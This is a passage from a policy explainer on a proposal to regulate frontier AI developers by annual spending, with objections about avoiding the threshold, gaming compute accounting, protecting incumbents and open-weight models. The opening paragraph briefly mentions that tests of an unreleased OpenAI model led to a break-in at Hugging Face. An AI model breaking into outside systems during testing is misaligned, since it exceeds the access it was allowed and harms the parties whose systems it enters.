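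For a company above the spending line, the proposal makes position in the stack largely irrelevant. OpenAI would be covered when it sells access to a model, runs ChatGPT or tests an unreleased model, so the regulator could have overseen the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Amazon, Google and Microsoft might also qualify because of what they spend on AI development, even though they also run clouds. The proposal leaves the duties open. They could range from regular disclosure to constant inspections like those at a nuclear power plant.

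Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, welcomes this approach and wants policy to focus on the companies that build AI and on who controls data, computing and models. The objections mostly concern the spending line:

- **Companies could avoid it.** A developer might split its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies are at the frontier that such tricks would be obvious. Creative accounting may be harder to spot. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could game the count if they were allowed to leave out repeated work and abandoned versions of a model.
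- **Spending isn't danger.** *The LLM Mirage* (2026) criticises AI security policy for defining the frontier by computing and chips instead of by effects observed in real operations. Spending is open to the same criticism. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI by performance, as systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. This would catch a cheap but very capable model, though companies and regulators could argue endlessly about the tests.
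- **It could protect the incumbents.** mtslive, in *taxi driver*, raises the fear that a very strict regime would let only the existing leaders bring new models to market. A high spending line reduces this risk by leaving newcomers alone, at least until they grow.
- **It could miss dangerous models from smaller companies.** Truth on the Market argues that Moonshot's Kimi K3 suggests that open-weight models may be only quarters behind the leading proprietary ones. If so, an ability that regulators examine carefully at OpenAI this year could be free to download next year.

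Ball and Ramakrishnan take the last objection most seriously and admit they have no very good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier. They still think the leading developers would need special attention, since new risks are likely to appear in their systems first. They also see some merit in combining the two kinds of trigger, as the FRONTIER Act does. The Act sets a computing threshold for every developer it covers and places heavier duties on those with more revenue and spending.

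The proposal was not meant to address hiring bias. A company that spent $200 million a year could supply the model behind most of the hiring tools on the market and still fall well below the proposal's spending threshold.
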